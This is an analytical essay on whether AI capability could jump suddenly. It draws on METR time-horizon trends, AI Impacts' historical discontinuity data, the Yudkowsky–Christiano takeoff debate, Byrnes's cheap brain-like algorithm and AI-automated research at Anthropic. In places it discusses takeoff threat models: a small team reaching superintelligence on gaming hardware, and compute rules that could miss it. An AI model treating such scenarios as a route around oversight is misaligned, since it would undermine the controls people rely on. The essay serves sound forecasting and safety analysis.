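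Faster growth in pretraining compute is unlikely to have caused the speedup in capability, at least at OpenAI. Cotra and Denain found a period of slow improvement in the company's pretraining loss that lasted until early 2026, so it covers o1, o3 and GPT-5. Capability sped up while pretraining loss did not, which suggests that the speedup came from later stages of training and longer thinking. GPT-5's smaller training run also suggests this.

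The effect of better data is harder to separate out. Labs have been devoting more of their training data to software engineering, which would raise time horizons faster than general ability. Reinforcement learning also depends on data, because labs need more good problems with checkable answers as they scale it up.

AI help with research can't explain the 2024 bend, because the index sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools were doing much for researchers, as Popst notes in an Alignment Forum comment. AI help is a more plausible explanation for the later speedup at Anthropic. According to Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026), METR guesses that this speedup was mostly due to AI.

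nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread still running in November 2026, offers a different explanation of that later speedup. The 2024 bend in the frontier was really a bend in OpenAI's models, which then took over the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025. Each company's progress roughly doubled in speed once, with a nearly straight line before and after. If both had benefited from separate causes in turn, we might expect the frontier to be moving four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic simply got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

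This would fit the idea that what matters is when a lab scales up the method. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, and the data for one company are sparse. METR also had access to internal evidence that outsiders have not seen. Davidson adds that METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, so both explanations may be partly right.

### Has the source run out?

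Popst and *METR Time Horizons* both argue that the faster pace is temporary, because labs were scaling up reinforcement learning from a very small size. Once it takes up a large part of a training budget, a lab can increase it only about as fast as the whole budget. *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024, and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027.

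This slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. The 3.6-month doubling time in METR's latest report is still about 10-fold growth a year. According to Epoch AI, the index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

But this isn't strong evidence that the original source still has a lot left. The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss came in February 2026, just when we might expect the cheap growth in reinforcement learning to be over, so better pretraining may have replaced it as the source of progress. The index and METR's measure showed no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model with much better pretraining might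 gain less from long thinking, which would hide some of its advantage.

Labs have also improved reasoning models by training them to use search engines and code interpreters, and by extending the method to tasks whose answers are harder to check. So far, reasoning looks more like the dynamo than the light bulb from the previous section, because a series of further gains followed the first.

The same could happen to the imagined lab if its tenfold method were a new stage of training that gave a threefold gain at first and the rest over a year of scaling up. Outsiders would see a jump equal to 4.4 months of usual progress, followed by a year in which progress was about 1.4 times as fast as usual. Most of them would probably describe this as a good year for AI, and progress would then return to its old pace.

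## How often have single inventions caused sudden jumps in the past?

Sudden jumps are uncommon in the history of technology, but a few have been enormous. Most of the evidence comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which collected historical cases to show how likely a discontinuity in AI might be. In 2018 AI Impacts had verified around five jumps, each equal to more than ten years of earlier progress, and described the base rate for all technologies as extremely low. By April 2020 it had found 88. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

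### How the researchers looked for jumps

AI Impacts asked friends, readers and users of Facebook and Quora to suggest technologies that might have improved suddenly, offered a reward for examples, and searched for pictures of abrupt graphs. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* reports about ninety suggestions, around fifty of which the researchers never finished looking into. They studied 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest structure and the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

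For each new record, the researchers measured the discontinuity as the number of years the old trend would have needed to reach that record, minus the years that had actually passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year until then, and now stands at 800. The rise of 200 equals 100 years of earlier progress but took 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers extended old trends as straight lines or exponential curves unless the data clearly had another shape. They counted jumps of more than ten years, called those of more than a hundred years large, and called a jump robust if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend.

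Only 20 of the 88 jumps were robust. For most of the others, the earlier data were too sparse or irregular to predict what should have come next. Ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust.

| Event | Measure that jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
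| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
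| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some of these events had little to do with an insight. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and as far as Grace can tell, it existed because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea. Its owners never filled its holds. Germany built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. It fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile. Such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building.

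These jumps were easier because few people had been trying to maximize ship size or altitude for its own sake. In the study, the 16 trends about product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. For AI, this suggests that jumps are less likely in pretraining loss, which labs work hard to reduce, than in a specific ability nobody has been training for.

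Four of the ten events were faster ways to cross the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, close to the record for ocean liners. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships' trend. Planes kept getting faster, but none could make the crossing until 1919, when one did it about four times as fast as the fastest liner. The Atlantic record jumped in one day, although planes had been improving gradually for sixteen years. Anyone following their speed and range could have predicted the jump, much as a lab can predict that a new method will overtake the old one by testing it at several sizes.

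### Nuclear weapons

In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. By 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful, according to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015). AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the old trend. It attributes the jump to nuclear reactions releasing vastly more energy than chemical ones, with nothing in between.

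Christiano usually expects a somewhat worse version of a technology to come first, but his post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* treats the atomic bomb as an exception. A bomb needs a critical mass of material to work, so engineers couldn't have built a much weaker, cheaper one first.

The United States had no idle supply of fissile material when it set out to build nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and about 90% of that went to factories and fissile material. This scale-up took roughly four years, which delayed the jump in explosive power but did not make it smaller. The practical effect was more gradual, because the country had built only nine bombs by its 1946 tests. Christiano estimates that nuclear weapons took about four more years to substantially overtake conventional explosives.

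Whether nuclear weapons were a sudden jump depends on the measure. In 2014 dollars, an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or about $111,000 including development, compared with about $10,400 for a ton of TNT. The TNT figure understates the cost of conventional bombs because it covers only the explosive. But nuclear weapons clearly didn't make explosive energy suddenly cheaper. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suggests that progress is smoother on measures people care more about, because they search harder for small improvements. She adds that the cost of delivering explosives might be an exception, since one plane could now do the work of many.

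Her post also considers a more general reason to expect smooth progress. If every possible project gets slightly cheaper each year, someone will start each one as soon as it is worthwhile, so nobody should find a project worth far more than it costs. Nuclear weapons are an exception because, as Yudkowsky's side argued in the 2021 debate, even physicists generally thought they were impossible a few years before they were built.

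People sometimes compare AI to a different nuclear event, in which a pile of fissile material goes from nearly inert to extremely reactive. Grace points out that this has nothing to do with the jump in explosive power. She is concerned with how much better one system is than the one before it. In a reply quoted in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, she says she doesn't see why an abrupt change during a system's training would matter if the finished system were not a jump over its predecessor.

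### Cheap aluminium

The Hall–Héroult process extracts aluminium from its oxide with an electric current. Just after its inventors patented it, the price of aluminium fell from $8 a pound in 1887 to $0.58 in 1895, according to a US Geological Survey report cited in AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* (2020). The price had fallen by only $1 in the previous fifteen years. If these figures are right, the drop equals about 100 years of earlier progress on a linear trend, or over 300 on an exponential one.

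The report's prices may be wrong, since other sources disagree with them, sometimes by orders of magnitude. The report also has no prices for most of those eight years, so we can't tell whether the price fell in one step or several. The researchers never finished the case or counted it among their jumps.

Aluminium is still a useful case because chemists had wanted to make the metal cheaper since the 1850s, so lack of interest can't explain a jump. The process needed a lot of electricity, which better dynamos had recently made affordable. A new algorithm could similarly exploit a lab's spare chips. Producers still had to build plants, which may have spread the fall in price over several years.

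### AlexNet

AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, is the case most like the imagined lab's method. Its inventors trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. They didn't need new factories or a long series of larger tests, and other teams were already competing on the same measure, so conditions were very favourable for a jump.

Programs in the contest labeled photographs, and an answer counted as wrong if the correct label wasn't among the program's five best guesses. The best error rate was 28.2% in 2010, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, and about 26% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet's error rate was 16.4%, while every other team's was above 25%.

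AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet's jump equaled three years of earlier progress, measured by the raw error rate. But halving a 2% error rate is presumably harder than getting from 50% to 49%, so AI Impacts prefers to extend the trend in the logarithm of the error rate, which gives four years, or in the reciprocal of the error rate, which gives six. All three estimates are very rough because they depend on a trend drawn through just two contests, and all three are below the ten-year threshold.

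Part of AlexNet's advantage came from hardware that its competitors weren't using. A frontier lab is less likely to gain that kind of advantage today, because its rivals also train neural networks on the best chips they can get.

### Big inventions without a jump

Penicillin was an important invention that didn't produce a clear jump. Researchers found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate in American cases of syphilis, one of the main diseases it treated, or in deaths from it. Deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could plausibly have been using penicillin widely. An earlier drug, called the "magic bullet", seems to have worked nearly as well for patients who took it, but taking it was much more unpleasant. Penicillin's biggest improvement may therefore have been to make treatment more bearable, but there are no good data on that.

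The Haber process for making ammonia, the basis of synthetic fertilizer, had an even larger effect on the world. It used about 60% less energy to capture nitrogen than a method from eight years earlier, but that method had already cut energy use by at least 50% in two years. The Haber process seems to have been a fairly ordinary improvement that happened to make fertilizer affordable. Farmers switched gradually, and production of a rival source of nitrogen didn't peak until 1945, thirty years after the Haber process reached industrial scale. AI Impacts first concluded that there was no jump, but has tentatively withdrawn that conclusion because of a problem with the data.

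### Is the sample representative?

Twelve of the 38 trends the researchers studied, or 32%, contained a large, robust jump. They treat this share as a loose upper bound for technology in general, because they looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps. But they could only study trends with enough data, so they may have missed real jumps. The printing press, for example, doesn't count as a large and robust case because the record of earlier book prices is so short and uncertain.

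Nuño Sempere tried to avoid both problems in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, which its editors presumably hadn't compiled with jumps in mind, and read about each one. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the jumps big. That is 24% of the technologies, a much higher rate than the 2018 description suggested. He guessed that a closer look would confirm a third of these as large and robust, so he estimated a rate of about 10%.

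His method was quick and subjective, and he suspected that his interest in discontinuities led him to see too many. A reply from the AI Impacts side pointed out that some entries on his list, such as robotics, are broad fields containing many technologies. Most broad fields may contain at least one jump even if jumps are rare. If AI is a broad field, we should perhaps expect a jump somewhere in it, but it could be in something as narrow as diagnosing one disease.

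Another objection is that technologies jump more in their early versions than when they are mature. It took large steps to build the first plane that could fly more than a few kilometres, while airliners now improve modestly each year. If AGI depends on a few new ideas, the history of mature technologies may be a poor guide to it. This objection is weaker if AGI comes from improving today's models. Sempere's data also don't show jumps bunched at the very beginning. Excluding printing, he found that the first big jump came 13 to 163 years after a technology began, counting from 1750 for older technologies, with an average of 88 years.

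### Are years the right unit?

Measuring jumps in years of past progress makes them look huge when the old trend was slow. The best explosive took about a thousand years to become roughly four times as powerful, so a further gain of about 2,250-fold equalled 7,000 years of progress at that rate. At the imagined lab's pace of 20-fold a year, the same gain would equal a little over two and a half years of progress. A ten-year jump, the smallest the researchers counted, would require a ten-trillion-fold gain.

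Measuring jumps in years is also awkward when progress is speeding up. The size of the largest warships followed a curve that rises towards infinity in the late 1860s. If we extend that curve instead of an exponential one, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of its time, not 400. The size of the jump depends on which trend we extend, as with the break in OpenAI's pretraining loss.

### How much should history change our minds about AI?

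According to Grace, the average trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump. Sempere's figures give a similar rate. He thinks about 10% of technologies have such a jump, and that those that do have about a 1% chance of it each year. Either way, the chance over a decade is about 1%. For AI, he guesses a 30% chance that it is one of these technologies and a 2% chance per year if it is, which gives 5% or 6% over a decade. He says he didn't reach these numbers in a principled way.

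Someone who expects a jump on this historical scale just because AI is important should therefore lower their estimate to a few percent per decade, while someone who thought such jumps almost never happen should raise theirs a little. The base rate should matter much less to someone who knows of a specific mechanism that could cause one, as a physicist who understood fission did in 1940.

History provides much weaker evidence against a jump equal to one or two years of progress than against a hundred-year jump, and at the current pace of AI progress even the smaller jump could be very dangerous. The researchers looked at only two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and each contained a jump of three to six years. Neither trend was chosen at random, but both are good reason not to take the rarity of hundred-year jumps as reassurance about smaller ones.

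The dataset also suggests that we should expect faster progress after a jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in pace, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the superconductor of 1987, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Grace warns that this was a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds for AI, a jump in capability will often come with a change in the pace of progress.

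## What kind of insight could still cause a sudden jump?

Large jumps have been rare, but that should matter less to someone who knows a mechanism that could cause one, as physicists did with fission. One candidate is a method whose advantage grows with scale and that researchers find very late, though they would probably notice so large a gain sooner. People who expect a much bigger jump usually point to other mechanisms. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes systems that do almost nothing until the last part is in place. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects a learning algorithm that needs so little compute that the usual delays would hardly apply.

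### Systems that need every part

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated Christiano's claim that a slightly worse AI will come before an extremely intelligent one. Yudkowsky accepted the claim but thought it proved little, because an almost critical nuclear pile also came before the first critical one, but only by about an hour.

If each generation of neutrons in a pile is k times as large as the one before, a starting population N becomes

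N × kⁿ

after n generations. With k = 0.999, only about 1 neutron in 22,000 remains after 10,000 generations. With k = 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. The two piles differ by 0.2% in k, but one dies out and the other runs away.

Yudkowsky thinks insights can work the same way, so a system with 19 of the 20 ideas it needs may be far less than 95% as capable as the finished one. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but none was simply a slower Flyer, with a fifth of its speed. Yudkowsky also knew of no currency that, a year before Bitcoin, had nearly all of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

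Christiano agreed that this happens all the time within individual projects. A neural network may learn almost nothing until someone adds batch normalization, a technique that makes training more stable. But he thinks it rarely happens to the best system in the world, because the teams that build such systems have already made the easy improvements. A new approach that improves faster could still overtake the old one. He expects its developers to start competing while it is still slightly worse, so that it doesn't first appear with a big lead.

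In a discussion a week later, Cotra helped Christiano and Yudkowsky state their disagreement more precisely. They considered how long a given AI system would need to make itself vastly superhuman without human help. They agreed that GPT-3 would never do it. Christiano expects that systems will eventually need a long but finite time, and guesses that this time will then halve about every year. If so, an AI that needs two years would arrive about 13 years before one that needs two hours, so the slower one would become vastly superhuman first. Yudkowsky expects a quick shift from systems that would never do it to systems that need only a short time.

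Yudkowsky also objected that Christiano's picture requires a world without valuable secrets. In that world, rich companies already know which line of research leads to powerful AI and are spending on it, so nobody can put $1 billion into the right approach before someone else has put in $100 million. He considers such a world possible but unusual, citing the Wright brothers and the builders of the first atomic pile, who he thinks worked outside the mainstream of much larger fields.

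### An algorithm that fits on a gaming card

Byrnes argued in 2025 that the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs more or less one learning algorithm in about 100 million similar units. The description of its design can't be very long, because it has to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes that also describe the rest of the body. Yet the same brain design, unmodified, let humans develop farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers that a fairly simple algorithm for general intelligence exists, that nobody has found it, and that language models don't have it.

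Byrnes estimated how much computing power AGI would need in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). Every second, the brain sends roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals through its synapses, the connections between neurons. If each signal is equivalent to about one arithmetic operation, a computer needs at most 10¹⁴ operations a second to match the brain, or a tenth of what an H100 chip can do. Byrnes thinks a program that ran the brain's algorithm directly, instead of simulating neurons, could need far less. He gave a 75% chance that a high-end gaming computer of January 2023 could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann.

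One reader objected that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so a comparable model would need 100 terabytes of memory, far more than a graphics card has. Byrnes replied that what the brain has learned would take up much less, by his estimate no more than about 100 billion bits, or roughly 12 gigabytes.

The estimate of 10¹⁴ is uncertain, and the report that Byrnes started from allowed up to 100 operations per signal. Even at that upper figure, about ten H100s could do the brain's work. The argument is weaker when it moves from what the brain does to what engineers can soon build. The brain is evidence that general intelligence can run on little compute, but not of how long it takes to find the algorithm or how well the first attempts would work.

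Byrnes also expects his algorithm to reach human level with a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP. The work left after the first impressive version would then take 0 to 30 person-years, so 15 people could finish it in two years. AI 2027, a forecast from the same year, estimated the comparable work at millions of person-years.

Byrnes's reason is that language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them capable quickly. A brain-like system would have to build up its own understanding, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing itself. It would attract little attention until it did things language models couldn't, and Byrnes thinks developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems by then.

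### What happens to the usual delays

If Byrnes is right, his algorithm would avoid almost everything that would slow down the imagined lab's tenfold method. It would do with 2 × 10²² FLOP what no existing model can do with the 10²⁶ the lab plans to use. Its efficiency multiplier would therefore be at least 5,000, equal to 34 months of progress at the lab's pace. The multiplier would be higher if the old methods couldn't match the algorithm with any amount of compute.

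Nearly every modern chip would become part of a hardware overhang. In 90 days, the lab's fleet could do enough arithmetic for about 140,000 such training runs. Today's graphics chips might not suit so different an algorithm, but even if they ran it at 1% of their normal efficiency, the lab could do 1,400 runs.

Labs would also skip most of the usual steps in scaling up a new method. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, a complete training run would cost about $40,000 and use a fiftieth of the compute that labs may need for one large test of an ordinary method. Byrnes doesn't rule out that a single run, started as a curiosity, could produce superintelligence.

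Rivals might have more time than this suggests. Byrnes expects AI built with the new method to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in zero to two years, while DeepSeek released a competitor to OpenAI's first reasoning model a little over four months after it came out. At the slow end of his range, a rival that recognized the method early could copy it. But he thinks few people would be paying attention, and that once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups could use it. Rules that rely on watching a few giant data centres would miss most of those groups.

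### Would a worse version come first?

Ryan Greenblatt replied that even a very different kind of AI would first appear in a weaker version. He expects developers would combine it with language models, so some of the gain would show up in the existing trend, and progress might speed up without a sudden jump. He also doubts that a simple core would make such an AI quick to develop. By his account, a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, but it took years of research to get them this far.

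The history of attention supports his view. Attention is the most important known insight in language modelling, and it first reached users in a worse version, added to an older kind of translation network.

Byrnes argues that progress would be gradual only if some component took a long time to get right and a system without it were impressive but not yet superintelligent. He can't think of any such component. He adds that researchers who got stuck on details could look them up in about 100,000 papers on the brain.

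Greenblatt argues that whether a new kind of AI system causes a sudden jump depends on its efficiency. He expects that the first such systems to match top experts might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. One rough estimate of the human figure is 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the first system would need 3 × 10²⁶, three times the imagined lab's planned run. Only a few companies could train it, and its importance would be obvious to all of them. At the imagined lab's fourfold yearly software progress, reducing the compute needed to the human level would take about five years.

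Byrnes has evidence, which he doesn't consider strong, that gaps like this can close faster. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that, apart from the Transformer, better core algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He concludes that researchers usually get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they find an approach, and that the later gains came mostly from data and scale. A brain-like system would depend much less on either, and cheap training runs would let researchers try ideas faster. This evidence leaves open how efficient the approach was when researchers first got it working, which is what Greenblatt's thousandfold gap is about.

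They also disagree about whether developers could use human text to speed up the early stages. Byrnes thinks that forcing a brain-like learner to repeat what people say would hinder its understanding, since people who hear a confusing remark ask what it means rather than repeat it. Greenblatt replies that developers only need to find some way to use the data, and would have a strong incentive to look for one. I find this persuasive, because most of today's reasoning models already combine imitation with learning from rewards.

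### Evolution as evidence

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a jump is the human species. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's design, but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. He infers that a small design change can add a lot of general ability. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build things, whereas AI companies are trying to make their systems useful at every stage.

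Christiano also thinks that the difference between chimpanzees and humans is mostly brain size. Yudkowsky objected that large dinosaurs could then have become intelligent first, since a bigger brain would have used relatively little of their energy. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Carl Shulman suggested an explanation based on how animals pack their neurons. In rodents, brain mass grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1.6, so ten times as many neurons need a brain about 40 times as heavy. In primates the power is about 1.1, so the brain needs to be only about 13 times as heavy. Elephants have three times as many neurons as humans, but 98% of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly controls movement. Shulman leans towards thinking that scale explains most of the difference, but says that nobody has cleanly shown it.

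A more direct argument for gradual progress is that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful to the animal. So if the brain combines 20 innovations, most of them should help even without some of the others. Researchers who knew only half of them might build something like an unskilled worker, or an expert that was extremely expensive to run.

One problem with this argument is that engineers wouldn't necessarily rediscover the parts in the order that evolution added them. If you copy a modern steam engine piece by piece, it may not move until the last piece is in place, even though the earlier designs all worked. It's also much easier to be useful to an animal than to be better than a language model, and a new method advances the frontier only when it overtakes the old one.

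The size of the jump then depends on how fast the new method is improving when it passes the old one. If it gains ten years of ordinary progress every year and its developers release a new version every three months, the first version to beat the frontier could be at most about two and a quarter years ahead. A ten-year jump would require the method to improve much faster or its developers to work in private for longer before releasing it.

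### How far ahead of its time was AlphaGo?

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Yudkowsky considers AlphaGo a clear break in the trend, but Christiano and colleagues found that this depends on the version. Differences in Go strength are measured in handicap stones, and programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980. The first strong version of AlphaGo, which beat the professional Fan Hui, was four or five stones better than the best program of four years earlier. More computing power during play accounted for about one stone of that gain, so this version was roughly on trend.

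Later versions of AlphaGo were ahead of the earlier trend. DeepMind rated the version that learned entirely by playing itself about 3,200 points above the 2012 program on Elo, the chess rating scale. At the old pace of about 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in about five. Some of the gain came from better hardware, and matches between versions of the same program exaggerate differences. Even so, Christiano's best guess was that it arrived about ten years early, the smallest jump that AI Impacts counts.

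Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the measure in hindsight to make the trend look smooth. But Christiano's graph of Go progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was only a year early. Shulman says his analysis of the trend was a big part of why he bet on AlphaGo to beat Lee. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objects that progress looked continuous only to people inside DeepMind, and that someone can always find a smooth measure afterwards.

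Christiano thinks the jump in Go happened because the problem was neglected until a large company took it up, and he doesn't expect a similar opening in general AI, which is heavily funded. But a brain-like algorithm might have more in common with Go, because most of the money goes to language models, while small groups work on alternatives that few investors follow.

### What if each tenfold gain bought more skill?

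An ordinary method could also cause a jump in ability if it arrived when each increase in effective compute added more ability than it does now. For recent language models, Greenblatt estimates a gain of one standard deviation per tenfold increase in effective compute. Redwood Research gives his higher estimates for two other cases, 2 to 4 standard deviations in Go and perhaps 2 to 6 for larger human brains.

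The Go figure comes from a training run of AlphaGo Zero, one of AlphaGo's self-taught successors. Between hours 15 and 40, it went from about the level of the world's 1,000th-best player to somewhat above the best. That is about 1.9 standard deviations for less than three times the compute, or roughly 4 for a tenfold increase. Greenblatt thinks progress within one run can look misleadingly fast, partly because the network's size isn't ideal for the early hours. Without the program's search through future moves during play, the figure might be closer to 1.

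The table shows what such returns would mean for the imagined lab, assuming a profession of 2 million people whose best member is about 5 standard deviations above the average.

| Skill gained per tenfold rise in effective compute | Time to go from average to best at the usual pace | Where the tenfold method takes an average system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 46 months | top 16% |
| 2 | 23 months | top 2% |
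| 4 | 12 months | about the 60th best |
| 6 | 8 months | beyond the best human |

In every row, the tenfold method is worth nine months of progress, so a graph of effective compute would show the same modest step. In the last two rows, however, one release could take AI from the level of a mediocre researcher to that of one of the best who ever lived. In those rows, AI would cross the whole human range in a year or less even without such a method.

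Greenblatt considers this plausible but unlikely, and expects about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase when AI matches top experts. Chess and Go programs took many years to get from amateur to champion, although AlphaGo Zero improved steeply during its training run. The brain-size figure is also uncertain, because it is extrapolated from small differences between people to a brain ten times as large.

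### How likely is a large jump?

In 2025, Greenblatt estimated a roughly 10% chance that a jump worth at least two years of progress will happen before AI can fully automate AI research, and a roughly 20% chance that one will happen before AI becomes far more capable than humans. He equated two years of progress with a 400-fold gain in effective compute, which matches the imagined lab's pace. He thinks people in AI safety somewhat underrate the possibility of such a jump.

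He is much more sceptical of the basement scenario. He put the chance at about 3% that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. Byrnes's central expectation is close to this, though he allows up to two years for the change and thinks the new kind of AI is probably 5 to 25 years away.

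Growth in AI investment since these debates counts against the sudden view. In 2021 Christiano expected investment to reach perhaps trillions of dollars before the most powerful systems arrived, and Yudkowsky said that his model more or less ruled this out. By November 2026 Anthropic alone had committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases. Greenblatt treated the earlier growth in investment as about 2-to-1 evidence for gradual progress. Evidence of that strength would lower 90% confidence in a sudden takeoff to 82%, a small change for someone with strong reasons to expect one.

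The other development is that METR now attributes most of the recent speedup at Anthropic to AI. That is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's prediction that language models would remain research tools, in the same category as programming software and search engines. It doesn't refute his claim that there is an algorithm that needs far less compute. But if language models keep improving, that algorithm would have to beat more capable models, so its arrival would be a smaller jump.

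We can't tell from the low rate of past jumps whether the algorithm exists. In another session between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger pointed out that its existence is a fact about the physical world, whatever most innovations have been like. In 2025, Byrnes compared the search for it to the search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still open despite a $1 million prize. People can want an answer badly for a long time without finding it. History is more useful for judging whether the first version anyone finds will be nearly complete.

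### What would separate the two views?

Rohin Shah, who followed the 2021 debate, doubted that Yudkowsky and Christiano could make a bet that would resolve in time, since they agreed about almost everything up to the final jump. But Shulman proposed, and Yudkowsky agreed, that huge kinks in loss graphs for programming or difficult mathematics problems would favour Yudkowsky's view. Shulman thought the kinks would have to come from one group's discovery, not from more compute, and be much larger than the Transformer's effect. Yudkowsky thought that something not much bigger than the Transformer might be enough, and didn't predict such a kink within three years.

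OpenAI's loss on its own code has since improved seven times as fast as before. This looks like Shulman's sign, but it may only be the delayed result of scaling up pretraining, which wouldn't count. The faster progress that Epoch AI linked to reasoning models is also a poor fit, because other companies soon had reasoning models too. A better candidate would be a large improvement at the same training compute that one lab could explain by a new method and that its rivals couldn't reproduce for a year.

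Yudkowsky suggested that the decisive method might show no big gain on existing tasks at first, but improve much faster with scale on tasks that few people test. Popular benchmarks may therefore not reveal it, but testing unusual algorithms at several sizes could do so early.

If Greenblatt is right, the first brain-like systems will be expensive and will probably appear inside large labs' products, adding something to a language model. The clearest evidence for Byrnes's view would be a small system, trained from scratch for a few thousand dollars, that learned to do something the best language models couldn't. Several years without such a system would be only weak evidence against his view, because he expects the method to look like a niche research topic until it is almost finished.

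## Would automating AI research make jumps more likely?

In the imagined lab, people find the tenfold method, test it and decide when to use it. Frontier labs now give much of this work to AI. That could produce more insights and get each one into a frontier model sooner. It could also start a feedback loop in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. Many people who expect a sudden jump think this loop is more likely to cause it than any single discovery.

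### What AI can speed up

At Anthropic, coding sped up first. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and in the second quarter a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that if the new code is as good and concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' total output. Some of his colleagues disagree.

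AI also runs small experiments quickly. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so labs shouldn't expect similar speedups on their real training runs.

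Choosing what to test has been harder to automate. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked several models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. In 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

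AI can't hurry the chips. Suppose that five of the nine months the imagined lab needs to get from a first small test to a release are people's work, and four are the running time of large experiments and the final training. If AI does the people's work s times as fast, the lab needs

months = 5/s + 4

If researchers worked 10 times faster, nine months of work would take four and a half. Infinitely fast researchers would save only another two weeks, because the other four months go to steps that don't speed up with them. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into a version of it, because its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

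Large tests also remain necessary. In one project, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute, but their result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

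### When does progress feed on itself?

Suppose AI does all of a lab's research on a fixed number of chips. A method that makes the AI twice as efficient lets the lab run twice as many copies of it on the same chips to look for the next method. Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

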